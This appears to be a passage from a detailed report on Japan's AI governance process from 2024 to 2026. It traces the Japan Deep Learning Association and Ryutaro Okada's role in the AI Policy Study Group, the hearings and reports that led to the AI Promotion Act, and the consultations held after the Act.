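In the consultation on the business guidelines, groups of creators and publishers asked for restrictions on training AI on pirated works, and some wanted binding law. AICJ defended the existing copyright exception for machine learning. JDLA's members had an obvious interest in that exception, but the ministries did not name JDLA in any of the copyright entries.

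## Okada on the AI Policy Study Group, and the AI law that followed

About six months after JDLA commented on the draft guidelines, its executive director, Ryutaro Okada, joined the AI Policy Study Group, which was examining whether guidelines were enough. The AI Strategy Council agreed to set up the group on 19 July 2024, by circulating papers instead of meeting, according to its *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). Okada attended the group's first meeting on 2 August and at least five of the six that followed. The minutes of those meetings attribute no remarks to him.

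### The members and their instructions

The group had 14 members, according to the Cabinet Office's list. Matsuo chaired it, with Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, as his deputy. Half the members were professors or lawyers. Okada is listed under his JDLA title, so he sat as the association's representative and not as an independent expert. Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT, Keidanren, a national association of consumer advisers and a software industry association also had people on the group. Nobody represented record companies or publishers. Some individuals later complained about this and asked the government to include the owners of AI training data among the members and witnesses.

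The first meeting, held jointly with the AI Strategy Council at the prime minister's office, lasted 40 minutes. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, told the members that in several surveys most people wanted some regulation of AI. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida closed the meeting with four principles for the group's work, which the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), give in full:

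1. Japan should deal with risks and promote innovation together, building on guidelines and matching its measures to the size of the risk.
2. The rules should be flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business.
3. They should work alongside other countries' rules and follow international guidelines.
4. The government should buy and use AI properly, partly because others would follow its example.

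Kishida left open whether Japan needed a law. But his first principle, which he announced before the group had heard any witnesses, was close to what JDLA had requested in February. A member who preferred soft law therefore started with an advantage.

### Okada's two slides

Okada submitted two slides, both about JDLA. The first gave its purpose, membership and main activities. The second was a diagram of how JDLA tries to spread the use of AI by attracting newcomers, training them, giving them somewhere to practise, publishing examples and helping companies turn ideas into businesses. The diagram also included awareness projects with the government and work on standards through JDLA's study groups. Okada did not ask for a law, oppose one or suggest how the government should regulate AI.

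The next slide in the file, which is easy to mistake for Okada's, came from another member, Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University. It quotes an OECD principle that people should be able to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge the result. Hirano cited the slide as his own submission in December.

The minutes record eleven unattributed opinions from members before Matsuo spoke. Thirteen members besides Matsuo attended, so the minutes may not include Okada's views.

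After the formal meeting, one member, also unnamed, said that foreign companies to whom they had explained the AI Guidelines for Business lost interest on hearing that there was no penalty. This supports JDLA's complaint that foreign companies feel less bound by Japanese guidelines, although the member thought the major companies did comply. The member wanted Japan to be restrained about hard law for the time being, but to consider using it to make companies disclose information, which JDLA had not proposed. The member also suggested certification or subsidies to reward conscientious companies.

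### The September hearings

On 10 September 2024 the group heard from two Japanese AI companies, ABEJA and Preferred Networks. The AI Policy Study Group's minutes (2024) do not identify either as a JDLA member. ABEJA had close ties to JDLA through Ryutaro and Yosuke Okada, but its witness, the lawyer Naohiro Furukawa, spoke for the company.

Furukawa argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system without knowing its use. He wanted Japan to regulate each use through the existing law for that field, together with soft law, and saw no need for separate rules on general-purpose models. He thought Japan seemed to lack AI regulation only because officials had not explained how existing laws applied to AI, which they could do in guidance. He also doubted the value of making developers publish their safety tests, because nobody could compare the results without a common method and test data,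 and because small companies could not test on the scale of OpenAI.

Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks also favoured existing laws and soft law. He thought the market would eliminate unethical AI because developers and their business customers feared for their reputations. He wanted the state to legislate only where this failed. He opposed rules based on a model's size because data quality increasingly mattered more than size. He also rejected starting with strict rules and relaxing them later, because a country that fell behind in AI would never catch up.

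When a member asked what existing law failed to cover, Fujimura knew of no concrete example. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that existing law is sufficient, because a company notices when its customers are angry, but a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that AI was involved.

The members were divided. One found the combination of existing laws and soft law convincing. Another thought existing laws would need additions as AI became more capable, and gave the example of driverless cars, which current rules were not written for. A third accepted that reputation mattered but wanted hard law, and enforcement of existing laws, for the most important matters. A fourth did not want to leave equality and human dignity to technical standards bodies. The minutes do not name these members, so it is unclear which view Okada took, or whether he spoke at all.

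Two days later, some much larger companies gave evidence. According to the minutes of that meeting (2024), Microsoft Japan asked for more binding rules than the two Japanese companies had. It proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government, and licensing the companies that run the computing infrastructure so that the government could check whether developers had done so. NTT preferred to start with guidelines, collect cases of actual harm, and legislate where they showed a need. This would avoid laws against problems that don't exist, but the government would legislate only after someone had been harmed. One member also pointed out that collecting the cases would be the hardest part.

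### The interim report

The group next met on 26 December 2024 to discuss a draft of its interim report. Five members submitted papers, but Okada did not. Miho Naganuma, whose role as Keidanren's representative was similar to his, presented a summary of Keidanren's survey of its members on Kishida's principles. She noted that it was not necessarily the federation's official position. The summary proposed treating existing laws and the business guidelines as a baseline, identifying the riskiest uses in each industry, and only then considering hard law. No comparable paper from JDLA is known.

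Hirano argued in a 14-page memorandum that ethics alone would not be enough. He was especially worried about software that judges job applicants' personality or emotions, which many researchers consider scientifically baseless. He wanted independent audits because an auditor whom the developer pays has little reason to find fault and may give "false assurance". He also suggested that regulators monitor self-regulation and threaten legislation if it failed. This would be a stronger form of soft law than JDLA had supported in 2024, because companies would know that ignoring it could lead to legislation.

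The draft proposed a stronger central body for AI policy, a national strategy and a new guideline based on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The state would investigate serious incidents, advise companies and inform the public. Medical devices and self-driving cars would stay under their own laws, and the new system would cover foreign companies as well as domestic ones. The minutes of the discussion (2024), which again leave the speakers unnamed, include praise for the draft's attention to start-ups and a warning that penalties would make everyone concentrate on the fine details of their duties.

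Later that morning the group and the AI Strategy Council approved the draft at the prime minister's office. Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, told ministers to prepare a bill, according to *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Matsuo said afterwards that the result went beyond a choice between hard and soft law by combining flexible guidance with some power for the state to investigate.

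The public could comment from 27 December to 23 January. The secretariat counted 4,217 comments from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. It named all 38, and JDLA was not one of them. Fujitsu, NEC and the consumer advisers' association commented even though their own people sat on the group, while Keidanren and the software association did not comment. Okada's seat on the group may still have made a comment from JDLA seem unnecessary.

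Many individuals wanted a law with penalties and a duty to disclose training data. Organisations were more concerned about the burden of investigations and certification, and young companies warned that reporting duties could use up their resources. The young companies made this argument to the government without help from JDLA, which had made a similar one for start-ups in 2024.

The comments changed little. Officials had drafted the bill at least in outline by January, when the Cabinet Office prepared an article-by-article explanation of it for the government's legal bureau. The group and the council approved the final report on 4 February 2025. *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that the secretariat told them the revisions had not altered the report's substance. One revision added the importance of retraining workers and improving AI literacy, which were JDLA's oldest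 causes, but it did not come from a JDLA comment.

### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It took effect on 4 June, according to Keita Nakayama (2025) of Waseda University in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*.

The Act mostly places duties on the government, which must set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, write a basic plan for AI and issue a guideline for those who develop or use it. The government must also collect information, investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and advise the companies involved. Under Article 7, businesses must cooperate with government measures, but there is no penalty if they refuse. Following the guideline is voluntary. The Act does not require companies to obtain a licence, submit to outside audits or publish their training data.

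The Act fits most of JDLA's public positions. JDLA had asked the government to remain cautious about hard law, and the Act, though binding, contains very little compulsion. It also promotes research, training and education, and calls on ministries to use AI actively, as JDLA and the AI Governance Association had suggested in 2024. JDLA had no known position on government investigations.

The Act does less to address JDLA's worry about foreign competitors. Officials can investigate a foreign company too, but cannot fine it for ignoring their advice. Penalties would have put more equal pressure on Japanese and foreign companies, but would also have meant the binding rules that JDLA wanted to avoid.

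In June 2025, a member of the AI Strategy Council defended the law's lack of penalties (*第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). The member argued that authorities often hesitate to use severe powers in unclear cases, so a milder law might let officials and companies raise problems sooner. That is plausible for companies that want to cooperate, but the government has little more than publicity to use against the others, and publicity works best on companies whose customers care. By May 2026, the LDP was calling for tougher measures in its White Paper 2.0.

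### The record after the Act

A new expert panel began work in September 2025, but Ryutaro Okada is not on its known attendance lists. The records of a separate AI advisory board at the Digital Agency mention a "Member Okada", but this could as easily be the lawyer Atsushi Okada, so they are not evidence of Ryutaro's views.

The government also held several short consultations. It gave the public a week, from 21 to 27 November 2025, to comment on outlines of the guideline and of the first AI Basic Plan, and another week in December to comment on the full draft of the guideline.

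| Consultation | Length | Comments | From organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, 2024–25 | 4 weeks | 4,557 | 340 |
| Guideline outline, November 2025 | 7 days | 352 | 54 |
| Basic Plan outline, November 2025 | 7 days | 603 | 171 |
| Draft guideline, December 2025 | 7 days | 377 | 69 |
| Draft revised Basic Plan, June 2026 | 5 days | 8,774 | 153 |

Commenters on the draft guideline disagreed over the same issues as in 2024. Some wanted mandatory labels on AI-generated material and more openness about training data. Others replied that identifying the owner of every piece of data would cost too much and hold back innovation. The government issued the guideline that December.

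The government can change the Basic Plan more easily than any other part of the new system, and intends to revise it every year for now. In the June 2026 draft, it encouraged organisations to try AI without waiting for certainty and promised to keep reviewing the rules, including the Act itself, so the absence of penalties may not be permanent. It also supported letting companies share personal data without consent for AI development that only produces statistics or similar results. JDLA had a study group on personal data in AI, but its opinion of this proposal is not known.

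No JDLA comment is known from any of the consultations after the Act. JDLA may still have commented, because the official summaries, unlike the ministries' file on the 2024 guidelines, do not name the people or organisations that did. In June 2026, for example, the Japan Association of New Economy complained that less than a week was too short to hear from industry, and asked for about a month. The official summary includes this complaint almost word for word without naming the association, and readers can identify the source only because the association published its letter.

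The government replied that it had set the short deadline because of its timetable. It promised to give industry more ways to express its views, including individual discussions. Such discussions could suit an association like JDLA better than a five-day consultation, but they would probably leave even less for outsiders to read.
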